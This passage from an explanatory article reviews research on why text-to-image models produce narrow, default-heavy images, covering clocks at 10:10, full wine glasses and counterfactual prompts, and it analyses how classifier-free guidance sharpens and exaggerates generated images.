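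Each score below is an average over 405 combinations of concept and feature. The middle column treats each prompt separately. The last column pools the six prompts for each concept and gives the study's main scores.

| Model | Single prompts | Six prompts pooled |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFloyd-M | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| DeepFloyd-L | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| DeepFloyd-XL | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
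| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| SDXL | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| SDXL-LCM | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2B) | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.32 | 0.47 |

In 39% to 56% of the combinations, depending on the model, at least 80% of the images showed the same option. SDXL drew 99.6% of its detectives as men. Not every low score indicates a fault, because a full score requires an even spread across the options. FLUX.1-dev scored 0 on whether "a rug at a palace" has a pattern because every rug it drew had one, but the rugs in most real palaces may all be patterned too. The list for bears included sloth bears and sun bears, so a full score would require as many of each as of grizzlies. The differences between models are more informative than the scores themselves, because all twelve models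 were tested on the same lists.

Larger models tended to be less varied, with a correlation of −0.70 between size and score. Rassin and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from twelve models with different designs and training data. In their table, the three DeepFloyd models, which are versions of one system in different sizes, differ by only 0.03. SDXL-Turbo, a version of SDXL trained to generate images in very few steps, scored 0.07 lower than SDXL despite being the same size. Stable Diffusion 3, with 2 billion parameters, scored the same as FLUX.1-dev, with 12 billion. Size may contribute, but something else that changed between 2022 and 2024 probably matters more.

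The same study found a correlation of 0.80 between variety and the share of images that GPT-4o could not classify, most of which lacked the requested object. Models that follow prompts more reliably tended to be less varied. The score leaves out the unclassifiable images, so they do not raise it directly, but misclassified images could. If GPT-4o misclassified one roof in ten at random, the collapsed generator's score would rise from 0.29 to 0.58. In a separate check on cake shapes, GPT-4o agreed with the human majority 88% of the time for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 91% for FLUX.1-dev, a difference too small to explain the gap in variety between the two models.

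### Captions that leave out the obvious

Rassin and colleagues trace low variety to the captions in the training data. People rarely write "yellow banana", because they take the colour for granted, so the photographs captioned just "banana" are mostly of yellow ones. A model trained on them will draw a yellow banana when the prompt doesn't specify a colour.

To test this, they used Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.4 and 2.1, whose training images were publicly listed in a collection called LAION. For 50 combinations of concept and feature, they gathered up to 150 captions that named the concept without indicating the feature. They measured the variety of the photographs that went with these captions, then generated 20 new images from each caption. The photographs scored 0.64 or 0.65, and the generated images 0.62, 0.62 and 0.68. The proportions were also similar. On average, one would have to change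 the feature in only 10% to 13% of the generated images to reproduce the mixture in the photographs. That figure rose to 17% or 18% with new prompts instead of LAION captions. For the collapsed house generator, it is 35%.

These three models had hardly collapsed relative to their training data, although both the models and the photographs fell well short of an even spread. The match supports the caption explanation, but rewriting the captions and retraining the model would be a stronger test.

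This explanation also accounts for only part of the loss of variety. The three Stable Diffusion models were among the most varied of the twelve, so their captions can explain a drop from 1 to about 0.64, but not the further drop to 0.47 in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev. The study did not examine the training images of those two models, which may have learned from narrower data or lost variety later, for example through preference tuning.

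### Human raters and a different ranking

Google DeepMind's human evaluation of November 2025 suggests the opposite. Albuquerque and colleagues compared three Google models, Imagen 2.5, Imagen 3 and Muse 2.2, with DALL-E 3 and Flux 1.1. They generated 20 images for each of 86 concepts, none of which involved people, and showed raters two sets of eight images at a time. The full study, including trials of the method, collected 24,591 judgements.

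In a trial using image sets whose correct ranking was known, experts who weren't told which feature to compare judged variety poorly. They chose the right answer 27% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among the four options. Naming the feature raised accuracy to 53%, and having the experts first count its different values in each set raised it to 78%. The main study used this counting method. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 did best, as neither was significantly less varied than any other model, and Imagen 3 was more varied than the older Imagen 2.5.

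The two studies can both be right because they tested different models. FLUX is the only family that appears in both, and in different versions. FLUX.1-dev tied for last place in a group that included the early Stable Diffusion models, while Flux 1.1 did well against four models from Google and OpenAI. These results are consistent if those four models are even less varied. The DeepMind study shows that a newer model can be more varied than its predecessor, but it tested no models from 2022, so it does not show that variety has increased between then and 2024.

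They also measured different things. The raters judged one prominent feature per concept, such as the colour of an apple, whereas Rassin and colleagues considered about four on average, including whether a cake was partly eaten. Counting the distinct values in a set of eight images also ignores most of the information about proportions. Suppose one model draws 85% red apples and 5% each of green, yellow and pink, while another draws half red and half green. Eight images from either model show about two colours on average, but the normalised entropy over these four colours is 0.42 for the first model and 0.50 for the second.

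Albuquerque and colleagues also argue that a model can produce more varied images without following the prompt less closely. Imagen 3, Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 all averaged 0.959 on an automatic test of prompt-following, even though Imagen 3's images were more varied. But all three scores were so close to the maximum of 1 that a trade-off would have been hard to detect.

A third study, *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026), supports the finding that newer open models produce a narrower range of images. It tested thirteen open models released between 2022 and 2025, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Qwen-Image. The researchers generated 100,000 images with each model, using only ImageNet category names as prompts, then trained a classifier on each set and tested it on real photographs. Classifiers trained on images from newer models tended to do worse. The researchers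 also measured coverage, the share of real images with at least one generated image nearby, and density, which rises when generated images crowd around real ones. Many of the generators that made poor training data had high density but low coverage, meaning that their images were believable but represented only a small part of the real range.

The researchers kept the guidance scale at a low 2, so stronger default guidance in newer models is an unlikely explanation. Unrealistic textures also lowered classifier accuracy, so it does not measure variety alone. When the researchers replaced the category names with detailed captions of real photographs, coverage rose considerably, especially for the generators that had done worst. The generators could produce much of the missing range when the prompts specified it, as GPT Image 2 did when Triaridis and colleagues gave it varied instructions.

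### Generated images against real ones for the same captions

An obvious test would compare ten generated images for a caption with ten real photographs for the same caption. Standard collections do not allow it, because each photograph has its own captions. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, get around this by pooling thousands of caption–image pairs. Most of their study concerns text, but it includes image models. They compute the entropy of the pairs, subtract the entropy of the captions alone, and take the exponential:

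exp(H(caption, image) − H(caption))

The score is roughly the number of distinguishable kinds of image left after accounting for the variety of the captions. The real and generated sets use the same captions, so a difference between their scores must come from the images.

With 10,000 captions from MS-COCO, the real photographs scored 28.5 for variety and images from SDXL, a 2023 model, scored 22.5. With 20,000 captions, the photographs scored 40.5 and the SDXL images scored 30.3, about three-quarters as much. The gap widened because the photographs added variety faster than the generated images did as the sample grew. Two other text-to-image models, U-ViT and PixArt, also scored lower than real photographs, as did four generators that worked from ImageNet categories, including BigGAN and diffusion models.

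This is better evidence of collapse than a low score against an even spread, because the reference consists of pictures that people took. But the scores keep growing with the sample size, so 30.3 is not a fixed count of what SDXL can draw. The scores also depend on the recognition network and do not show which features are missing. Part of the gap could come from the lighting and clutter of amateur photographs rather than the shapes of roofs. MS-COCO is also only a stand-in for photographs in general, since SDXL was trained on a different and much larger collection.

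### Models of 2026

The best-known rankings of current models mostly measure abilities other than variety. For *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated 18 models from 1 to 10 on quality, aesthetics, match to the prompt, real-world fidelity and creative generation. GPT Image 2 came first with an overall score of 9.10. None of the five ratings measures how much images for the same prompt differ, and GPT Image 2 had the lowest Vendi score of the three models that Triaridis and colleagues tested. *GenOlympiad* (2026) tests models including GPT-Image-2.5, Seedream 5.0 Pro and Nano Banana Pro on abilities such as rendering text, following counterfactual instructions and keeping to the laws of physics. Nano Banana Pro leads with 40.0 out of 100 on the more lenient scoring. A model could rise in either ranking while its images became more alike.

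Researchers studying variety can test open models more thoroughly. *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance* (2026) generates several images together and steers them apart, using SDXL, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.2-klein. It compares methods by how much image quality remains at a given level of variety, so quality and variety still have to be balanced, even on a 2026 model.

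For closed products, the Vendi scores of 2.2 to 3.8 for ten images are still the most direct figures, but there is no matching score for real photographs. MS-COCO can't provide one because it contains only one photograph of that particular cat curled up next to a teddy bear. The nearest substitute is GPT Image 2's score with details sampled from photographs, which was about three times its score for the bare caption.

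## Defaults learned from photographs and captions

Measuring a model's default takes one kind of prompt, and measuring its ability to depart from that default takes another.

Take the roof of a house again, and let p(v | prompt) be the share of a model's images that show option v. The strength of the default is its share when the prompt leaves the roof open. The ability to draw an option is that option's share when the prompt asks for it:

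strength of the default = the largest p(v | "a house")

ability to draw flat roofs = p(flat | "a flat-roofed house")

Suppose a model puts gables on 95% of the houses it draws for the prompt "a house". If 98% of its pictures for "a flat-roofed house" have flat roofs, the added word overrides the default. If only 5% do, the word has no effect, which is a much more serious fault. Ten pictures for "a house" would not show whether the model has this fault.

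### Two scores for one model

Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested models on 30 everyday objects in *DIMCIM*. Their Does-It Metric measures what a model draws unasked, and their Can-It Metric measures what it can draw on request. They took MS-COCO captions without people in them and had a language model rewrite each one in two ways. A coarse prompt leaves out the object's visual features ("The dog plays in the grass"). A dense prompt adds one ("The brown dog plays in the grass"). The collection has 930 coarse prompts and 14,641 dense ones.

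For each image, a vision-language model estimates the probability that the picture shows, for example, a brown dog. It does the same for the other colours on the list. The score of option a for prompt p is

S(p, a) = mean probability of a − mean probability of the other options

The Does-It score is 1 minus the average absolute value of S over the coarse prompts. The Can-It score is the average S of the requested option over the dense prompts. With a perfect judge and two kinds of roof, a generator that draws 60% gables has S values of 0.2 and −0.2, so its Does-It score is 0.8. One that draws 95% gables scores 0.1. If 90% of the pictures for "a flat-roofed house" have flat roofs, S for that prompt is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and this value is included in the Can-It average.

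The range of possible Does-It scores narrows as the list of options grows. A model that always drew the same one of four options would still score 0.5. The features in this collection have between three and four options on average, so small differences between models matter more than they seem to. In the table, LDM2.1 and LDM3.5L are Stable Diffusion models, and Flow-Int is unreleased.

| Model | Parameters | Does-It | Can-It |
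|---|---|---|---|
| LDM2.1 | 1.5 billion | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int | 1.9 billion | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| LDM3.5L | 8.1 billion | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.785 | 0.326 |

Teotia and colleagues describe a trade-off across models from 1.5 to 8.1 billion parameters, in which larger models follow prompts better but produce less varied images when the prompt leaves details unspecified. FLUX.1-dev only partly fits this pattern. It has the least varied defaults, but it follows requests less well than the smaller LDM3.5L and struggled to draw a boat on land, which the other models managed.

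Size may not be the cause. The researchers ran all four models at a guidance scale of 7.5, but *GenOlympiad* lists 3.5 as the default for both FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, so the two largest models may have run at more than twice their usual setting. In Flow-Int alone, raising the scale from 2 to 7.5 lowered the Does-It score by 0.037, more than the whole gap between the four models, and raised the Can-It score by 0.054.

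The results for individual objects are easier to interpret. Every model mostly drew airliners for "airplane", wooden tables for "table" and perched birds for "bird". The models could also draw military aircraft and glass tables when the prompt named them, so those defaults were strong but easy to override.

Some models struggled to produce their own defaults when the prompt asked for them. LDM3.5L drew birds with closed wings when the prompt didn't mention wings, but had difficulty when it asked for closed ones. Flow-Int had the same trouble with full refrigerators. A plausible reason is that people mention a bird's wings mainly when they are spread, so the word "wings" leads the model to draw spread wings whatever adjective comes before it. Asking for a bed "without pillows" also tended to produce pillows.

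### How closely defaults follow the training images

To find out where the defaults came from, Teotia and colleagues used a version of Flow-Int trained only on CC12M, a public collection of captioned web images. They found the training images that showed each object and scored its features the same way as in the generated images. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85 across all object-feature pairs. For instance, ceramic bowls scored high in both sets, and wooden bowls scored low.

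The correlation is good evidence that the model's defaults follow its training images, but it does not show that the defaults are only as strong as the imbalances in those images. The correlation would have been perfect even if the model had doubled every imbalance. The same vision-language model classified both the photographs and the generated images, so a consistent error, such as labeling every shiny bowl as ceramic, would also raise the correlation.

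Flying birds were an exception. They were relatively common in the training images, but the model rarely drew one unless the prompt asked for it. Teotia and colleagues conclude that adding more photographs of a neglected option may not be enough. Captions could explain this case, which would fit what Rassin and colleagues found about bananas. If people usually mention that a bird is flying, the photographs captioned just "bird" mostly show perched ones. The comparison would not reveal this because it counted every photograph of a bird, regardless of caption.

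### Three clocks and four requests

Clocks make a cleaner test than birds, because two angles settle whether a picture shows the requested time. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, tested 52 models on 7 October 2026 through Magnific, a commercial platform that offers models from many companies. Every prompt asked for three identical clocks in a row, as wristwatches, wall clocks or old-fashioned alarm clocks. The description of the objects stayed the same, and only the request about the time changed:

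- No time at all.
- The times in digits: 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20.
- The positions of the hands in words. For 2:35, the hour hand sits seven twelfths of the way from 2 to 3, and the minute hand exactly on the 7.
- The same words plus an attached drawing of three plain dials with the hands in place.

All 52 models received the request that named no time. The 20 current models also received a request for each of the three clock times, and they received each of the four requests three times for each kind of clock. The order of the three clock times rotated between rounds. Each request produced one image, and the author kept every image.

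Two AI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, then read every dial without knowing which model had drawn it or what time the prompt had specified. A clock counted as correct if the minute hand was within five minutes of its target and the hour hand within 0.6 of an hour. The readers agreed on 96% of the dials. A third model and then the author settled the rest. No human has yet checked a sample of the dials the readers agreed on, so any errors they shared remain in the results.

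When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. The default persists in newer models, with a rate of 69% for the 20 current models and 62% for the 32 older ones. The table covers the current models, and its last row excludes two that do not accept a reference drawing.

| Request about the time | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69% |
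| Digits | 34% | 21% |
| Hands described in words | 30% | 18% |
| Words plus drawing | 75% | 2% |

Writing the time in digits moved many clocks away from 10:10, but they were still wrong. Careful descriptions of the hands did no better than digits (a difference of −4 percentage points, 95% interval −10 to +1). On the models that accept a drawing, using one added 37 points compared with digits. The pattern was the same on Higgsfield, a second platform that offers 12 of the same models, where 54% of images were fully correct with digits, 50% with descriptions and 81% with the drawing.

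These averages combine models that nearly always draw the requested times with models that never do. With digits, 43% of individual clocks were correct. If successes had fallen at random, all three clocks would have been right in about 8% of the images, but they were right in 34%.

| Model | Clocks at 10:10 with no time requested (of 27) | Correct images, digits (of 9) | Correct images, words (of 9) | Correct images, drawing (of 9) |
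|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 22 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Flux.3 Image | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 24 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Seedream 5 Pro has a strong default of drawing clocks at 10:10, but requesting a time in digits overrides it completely. MAI Image 2.5 has an equally strong default, and requesting a time in digits or words changed none of its clocks. Ideogram 4.5 seldom draws 10:10 unasked, yet it never drew all three requested times from text, so a weak default does not imply that a model can follow the request.

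GPT 2.5 Sunburst, one of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 models, has only a weak tendency to default to 10:10 and drew every requested time. The trade-off in *DIMCIM* therefore doesn't always hold, at least for this feature. But the experiment grouped together all times other than 10:10, so the model could default to another time that these figures don't show.

The scores of individual models are rough because each cell has only nine images. On Higgsfield, Nano Banana Pro got 3 of 18 images right with digits and 8 of 18 with the drawing. Flux.3 also got 8 of 18 right with the drawing.

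In six images from a pilot run, the model printed the requested time on the dial, for example in the date window, but left the hands at 10:10. Cazzaniga suggests that text fails because the link from a description to drawn geometry is weak, while the model's tendency to draw 10:10 is strong. The drawing supplies the geometry directly, but it also made some dials plainer. A plain dial may be easier to draw or read, so the 37-point gain mixes the two effects.

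### Angles as words and angles as numbers

Older models do even worse. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1 for single clocks at each of the 48 quarter-hours. Fewer than 1% of the clocks had both hands within 6 degrees of the right position. This limit is stricter than Cazzaniga's, since the minute hand moves 6 degrees in one minute.

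The average error, which is more informative than the success rate, was between 88 and 92 degrees across the four models and three automatic clock readers. A clock stuck at any single time would be wrong by 90 degrees on average over these 48 targets, so by this measure the requested time had practically no effect on where the hands were drawn.

The researchers also counted which times the models drew when the requests varied. The most frequent was 10:10, with these shares of the readable clocks:

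| Model | Share at 10:10 |
|---|---|
| Flux.2 | 48.0% |
| Gemini Nano Banana | 47.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 33.7% |
| Flux.1 | 26.2% |

The Nano Banana figure comes from 100 images and the others from 1,000 each.

Models have similar trouble drawing a pizza with a slice missing. When the prompt specified what percentage of a round object to show, the four older models came within 10 percentage points about 20% of the time, a rate they could have matched by drawing half a pizza every time. The fraction they drew was almost uncorrelated with the fraction requested, and they often drew a whole pizza or a conventional slice.

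Güzelant and colleagues then trained an addition to Stable Diffusion 2.1 that receives the angles of the clock hands as numbers. For 2:35, the hour hand is at 77.5 degrees and the minute hand at 210. Each angle θ enters as the pair (sin θ, cos θ), so neighbouring times have similar inputs. 11:59 and 12:00 look quite different in digits, but the sines and cosines of their angles are almost the same. Accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on the reader.

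### Where 10:10 comes from

*Why Is 10 Past 10 the Default Setting for Clocks and Watches* (Karim, Lützenkirchen and colleagues, 2017) reports that watch advertisements have commonly shown 10:10 since the 1950s. In the 1920s and 1930s they almost always showed 8:20. Both times place the hands symmetrically and leave the maker's logo visible, but 10:10 looks like a smile and 8:20 like a frown.

In one experiment, 46 people viewed photographs of 20 watches, each set to 10:10, 11:30 and 8:20. They found 10:10 more pleasant than the other two times, though none noticed that the watches showed only three times. They were also less reluctant to buy a watch set to 10:10 than one set to 11:30, but the difference between 10:10 and 8:20 narrowly missed statistical significance. In a second experiment, 23 people judged that 10:10 resembled a smiling face. The resemblance may not fully explain the preference,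 because people may like upward-pointing lines anyway.

Models probably learned to show watches at 10:10 because advertisers chose that pose and their photographs filled the training collections. Cazzaniga's experiment does not test this explanation, because nobody in the study examined the training images and the platforms do not show whether a rewriter adds a time to the prompt. People also like watches set to 10:10. If raters share that preference, preference tuning could strengthen the default even without more such photographs.

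Güzelant and colleagues partly tested whether the training photographs explain why older models ignore the requested time. Their 10,406 training images covered almost every minute of the clock face, and times near 10:10 were less than half as common as the average. When they trained the same Stable Diffusion 2.1 on these images with the time written in the prompt, it still drew the right time in less than 1% of cases. A shortage of photographs showing times other than 10:10 therefore cannot be the only reason, and the form in which the network receives the time also matters.

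That result is about whether a model can draw a requested time, and it doesn't explain why 10:10 is the default. The paper reports how often the retrained model was right, but not whether it stopped drawing 10:10. The retraining also changed only a small part of one old model and left the component that processes the prompt unchanged. GPT-Image-2.5 and Seedream 5 Pro draw requested times when the prompt gives them in ordinary digits, so a text prompt can be enough in a system built differently.

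### A wine glass filled to the brim

The full wine glass became another popular test because people rarely fill a wine glass to the top, let alone photograph it. In July 2025, Rapidata's *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses* reported that Flux and Gemini 2.5 Flash could not produce one, while GPT-4o came close and sometimes succeeded. Asking for a glass "filled to the brim" instead of a "completely full" one gave similar results.

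Rapidata, which sells human ratings, then trained Stable Diffusion on about 12,800 pairs of pictures the model had generated. People chose which picture in each pair better met a list of requirements. The glasses gradually filled up. The training did not require photographs of full glasses, since the model learned from its own pictures. In another trial the glasses were full, but the contents looked more like beer. Rapidata remarks that models seem to fill glasses with beer more easily than with wine, which would make sense if photographs of full beer glasses are common.

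The wording of the test matters, because a "full glass of wine" in a restaurant is not full to the rim. In *Follow Up*, a user's post about Nano Banana 2, a request for one produced what most restaurants would call full, with space above the wine. The model may have followed the ordinary meaning of the phrase. OpenRouter's current *Media benchmarks* avoid the ambiguity by asking for white wine level with the rim, in an upright glass seen from the side.

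For late-2026 models, the evidence on wine glasses is much thinner than the evidence on clocks. Mew Design's *Nano Banana Pro Aces the "Clock and Full Wine Glass" Test* shows a clock at 11:15 beside a glass filled to the brim. The model can therefore produce both together, but this is a single picture on the website of a company that sells access to the model. In Cazzaniga's experiment, the same model got none of nine images right with the times in digits. One success is little evidence of how often a model succeeds, and a fair test of the wine glass would need many images from each model, as the clock study had.

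The problem extends to other containers and states. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) uses prompts for objects such as a cup of coffee filled to the brim and a completely full egg carton, and reports that closed commercial models also fail on prompts about an object's state.

### Requests that contradict convention

Testers picked clocks and glasses because models were known to fail on them. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and contrary requests across 1,092 scenarios from physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology. Each scenario has three prompts: one follows the real world, one changes a rule and states what the picture should show, and one changes the rule but leaves the model to work out the result. To take an invented example, the changed rule could be that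 ice sinks in water.

Every model scored lower when the prompt contradicted how the world works. SANA 1.5, an open model, fell from 0.82 out of 1 on ordinary prompts to 0.35 when the prompt stated the contrary outcome and 0.23 when the prompt left it unstated. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which gives a contrary image zero if the model failed the matching ordinary prompt, but SANA did too well on ordinary prompts for this rule to explain the whole drop. Nano Banana Pro held up much better than the open models.

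Lei and colleagues also replaced the familiar names of objects and features with descriptions that meant the same thing, and scores on the contrary prompts improved. If a default is tied partly to a word, avoiding that word weakens the default even though the requested picture stays the same.

*GenOlympiad*, from October 2026, includes even harder prompts. One is for a novelty compass whose red needle points south, toward the noon sun. Models tend to draw an ordinary compass, with the needle pointing away from the sun. In another, the captain of a football club's bottom team celebrates while the top team's substitutes hold their heads in their hands. The prompt includes the match results but not the ranking, and models tend to draw the winners celebrating.

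The table gives scores out of 100 for these counterfactual prompts. The strict score counts only pictures that meet every condition, and the lenient score gives partial credit.

| System | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 38.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 with prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 48.7 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 27.8 | 39.3 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 24.1 | 36.0 |
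| GPT-Image-2.5 | 23.0 | 36.4 |
| FLUX.2 pro | 6.0 | 15.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 2.9 | 6.7 |

The researchers discarded prompts that were too easy for five leading models, so the low scores do not show that current models fail three-quarters of all unconventional requests. Their notes on unsuitable prompts include a counter-intuitive mirror scene that both GPT-Image-2 and Seedream drew correctly. GPT-Image-2.5 scored 23.0 on the strict measure in its first run and 18.4 in its second, so the order of the three leading image models is uncertain.

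A model that is good at overriding one convention can be bad at overriding another. Nano Banana Pro did best of the image models on these prompts but was among the worst at setting clocks, while GPT-Image-2.5 set every clock correctly but failed most of these prompts.

Many of the prompts require some reasoning, such as working out which team came last. A language model that rewrites the prompt for the generator can do this reasoning, which probably explains much of the gain from rewriting. GPT-6 Astra writes a program that draws the picture, so it can place a compass needle by its coordinates. Its pictures scored higher than GPT-Image-2.5's on following the prompt but lower on looks, at 4.61 out of 10 against 5.51.

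## How guidance pulls images toward a prototype and exaggerates them

A model learns its defaults during training, but the sampling method can strengthen them. Classifier-free guidance amplifies the difference between the network's prediction with the prompt and its prediction without it, and the guidance scale sets how strongly. When Teotia and colleagues raised one model's guidance scale from 2 to 7.5 without changing the network, its pictures of everyday objects became less varied.

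### Two predictions at every step

Guidance needs a network that works both with and without a prompt. Ho and Salimans trained one network for both jobs by withholding the label in a random 10% or 20% of the training examples. At each sampling step, the program runs the network twice on the same noisy image z, once with the prompt c and once without it. It then combines the two estimates of the clean image:

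x̂_g = g · x̂(z, c) + (1 − g) · x̂(z)

Here g is the guidance scale. At g = 1, the estimate without the prompt drops out, leaving ordinary sampling. When g is above 1, that estimate has a negative weight, so the sampler moves away from it.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the network predicts 0.6 for a pixel with the prompt and 0.5 without it. The combined estimate is 0.8 at g = 3 and 1.25 at g = 7.5, which is brighter than white. Most text-to-image models work on a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels, but the same arithmetic can push those values out of their usual range.

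Developers of GANs could already trade variety for quality by narrowing the range of random numbers fed to the generator. The obvious equivalents for diffusion models, such as adding less noise during sampling, produced blurry pictures. In 2021 Dhariwal and Nichol made the trade possible by using a separate image classifier to steer each step toward pictures it could recognise. But this required a classifier trained on noisy images, and it raised the suspicion that the steering improved the usual quality scores only by fooling the recognition networks used to compute them. Classifier-free guidance removed the classifier and needed only a one-line change to the training code and another to the sampling code, though it doubled the number of network runs per step.

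Ho and Salimans measured the effect on ImageNet pictures 128 pixels wide. They reported FID, which measures the distance between generated images and a set of real ones, and the Inception score, which mainly rewards images that a recognition network can identify with confidence.

| Guidance scale g | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
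| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 19.77 | 407 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improved both scores, probably because it removed more flawed images than good ones. With more guidance, individual pictures became easier to recognise, while the set as a whole moved away from the real photographs. Ho and Salimans also noticed saturated colours at g = 4.

Text-to-image developers usually set the guidance scale well above 1.3. The default for FLUX.1-dev is 3.5, for example, although the same number can have different effects in different models. Developers use high settings partly because a network's response to the prompt is often too weak for the image to match the prompt well, according to *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025).

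Ho and Salimans warned in 2022 that this loss of variety could be harmful in deployed models, because variety matters where some parts of the data are already underrepresented. They suggested that future work look for ways to improve quality without reducing variety.

### The sharpened distribution

The common account of guidance treats it as ordinary sampling from a different distribution. If p(x | c) is the probability of an image with the prompt and p(x) is its probability without it, guided sampling should produce images in proportion to

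p(x | c)^g · p(x)^(1 − g)

This formula comes from the link between a network's prediction and the direction in which log-probability rises. Adding two such directions, weighted by g and 1 − g, gives the direction for this product.

In the earlier example, 60% of houses for the prompt "a house" have gabled roofs and 40% have flat ones. If the two roofs are equally common without the prompt, then at g = 3 the gabled houses get a weight of 0.6³ × 0.5⁻² = 0.864 and the flat ones 0.4³ × 0.5⁻² = 0.256. Rescaled to add up to 1, these weights give 77% gabled and 23% flat. At g = 7.5 the split is 95% to 5%. Even a network that had learned the right proportions would therefore produce images that look like the result of mode collapse.

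The result depends heavily on the assumed share of gabled roofs in images without the prompt. If that share were also 60%, the mixture would stay at 60 to 40 for every g. If it were 80%, guidance at g = 3 would reduce gabled roofs to 17%. Under this account, guidance favours whatever the prompt makes more likely, which need not be whatever is most common.

Researchers still use the sharpened distribution as an approximation. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain that guided images look alike because guidance concentrates probability on the dominant kinds of image and suppresses the rest.

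### Why guided sampling does not follow it

The directions the sampler follows do not lead to the distribution in the formula, because the formula applies to clean images and the sampler works on noisy ones. At each step, the sampler sharpens a distribution that already contains noise, which gives a different result from sharpening the clean distribution and then adding noise.

Pfrommer and colleagues credit this observation to a 2023 paper by Du and colleagues. They also report Bradley and Nakkiran's 2024 finding that, under guidance, a deterministic sampler and one that adds fresh noise produce different distributions, neither of which is the sharpened one. Without guidance, the exact versions of both samplers produce the same distribution.

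*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the gap with an example in which each image is a single number. Images for "house" lie between 1 and 2, and images for "tent" lie between −2 and −1. A house at 1.2 is as certainly a house as one at 1.9, so the sharpened distribution for "house" is the same at every guidance scale. But guided sampling pushes the houses toward 2, the end farthest from the tents. The paper proves that nearly all samples end up close to 2 as guidance grows, although the remaining distance shrinks slowly.

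Chidambaram and colleagues call these extreme examples "archetypes". Guidance pushes the image toward them while it is still noisy. At that stage, the prediction without the prompt is a blend of houses and tents, so moving away from it means moving away from tents. Houses at 1.9 are no more common in the data than houses at 1.2, so the exaggeration comes from the sampling method alone.

A strongly guided sample can overshoot 2 before it returns. A real network has little training data in that region, and its errors can keep the sample from coming back. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that however small the network's error, there are cases in which strong enough guidance leaves most samples outside the range of the data. This is one possible explanation for the distorted pictures that appear at very high guidance scales. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the highest scale at which the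 path does not overshoot and turn back.

### Magnified features and a crowded centre

Chidambaram and colleagues assume that the network covers the full range of images when it has no prompt. Pfrommer and colleagues doubt this, because images generated without a prompt are usually much worse than those generated with one. Their November 2026 analysis starts from the opposite assumption.

In this model, the images for a prompt form several clusters, one for each kind of image. The clusters all have the same bell-shaped spread, and their centres are equally far from a common midpoint. Without the prompt, the network represents images as a single bell-shaped cluster around that midpoint. Its predictions are otherwise exact, and the sampler adds no noise as it generates an image.

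These assumptions allow an exact formula for the guided distribution:

p_g(x | c) = W(x) · M_g(x)

M_g is a magnified version of the original clusters. A cluster centred at μ moves to m + g(μ − m), where m is the midpoint, and its variance becomes g times as large. This explains the exaggeration, because whatever sets a kind of image apart from the midpoint grows with g.

The weight W(x) accounts for the loss of variety. Every image x grows from some starting noise n, and

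W(x) ∝ exp(−(g − 1)‖n‖² / 2g)

where ‖n‖ is the strength of that noise in units of the cluster's spread. The weight is highest for the image that grows from zero noise and lower for images that grow from strong noise. It is needed because sampling would produce the magnified clusters exactly if the starting noise had a variance of g, but the sampler starts with a variance of 1. It therefore reaches the images that need strong noise less often, and those near the zero-noise image more often.

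The one-dimensional case has two equal clusters, centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. At g = 3, magnification alone would move the right-hand centre to 9. With the weight included, the median of the right-hand samples is about 8.1, and their middle half spans 1.8 units, compared with 1.35 before guidance and 2.3 with magnification alone. The cluster ends up much farther out and a little wider, but narrow for its distance from the midpoint. Both clusters keep half of the samples, and the zero-noise image falls between them at 0, where there are hardly any samples.

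When clusters differ in size, guidance also changes each cluster's share of the images. Suppose 60% of houses have gables and form the cluster at 3, and the other 40% have flat roofs and form the cluster at −3. The same formula then gives the shares in the last column below, which are less extreme than those of the sharpened distribution.

| Guidance scale g | Gabled, sharpened distribution | Gabled, model of Pfrommer and colleagues |
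|---|---|---|
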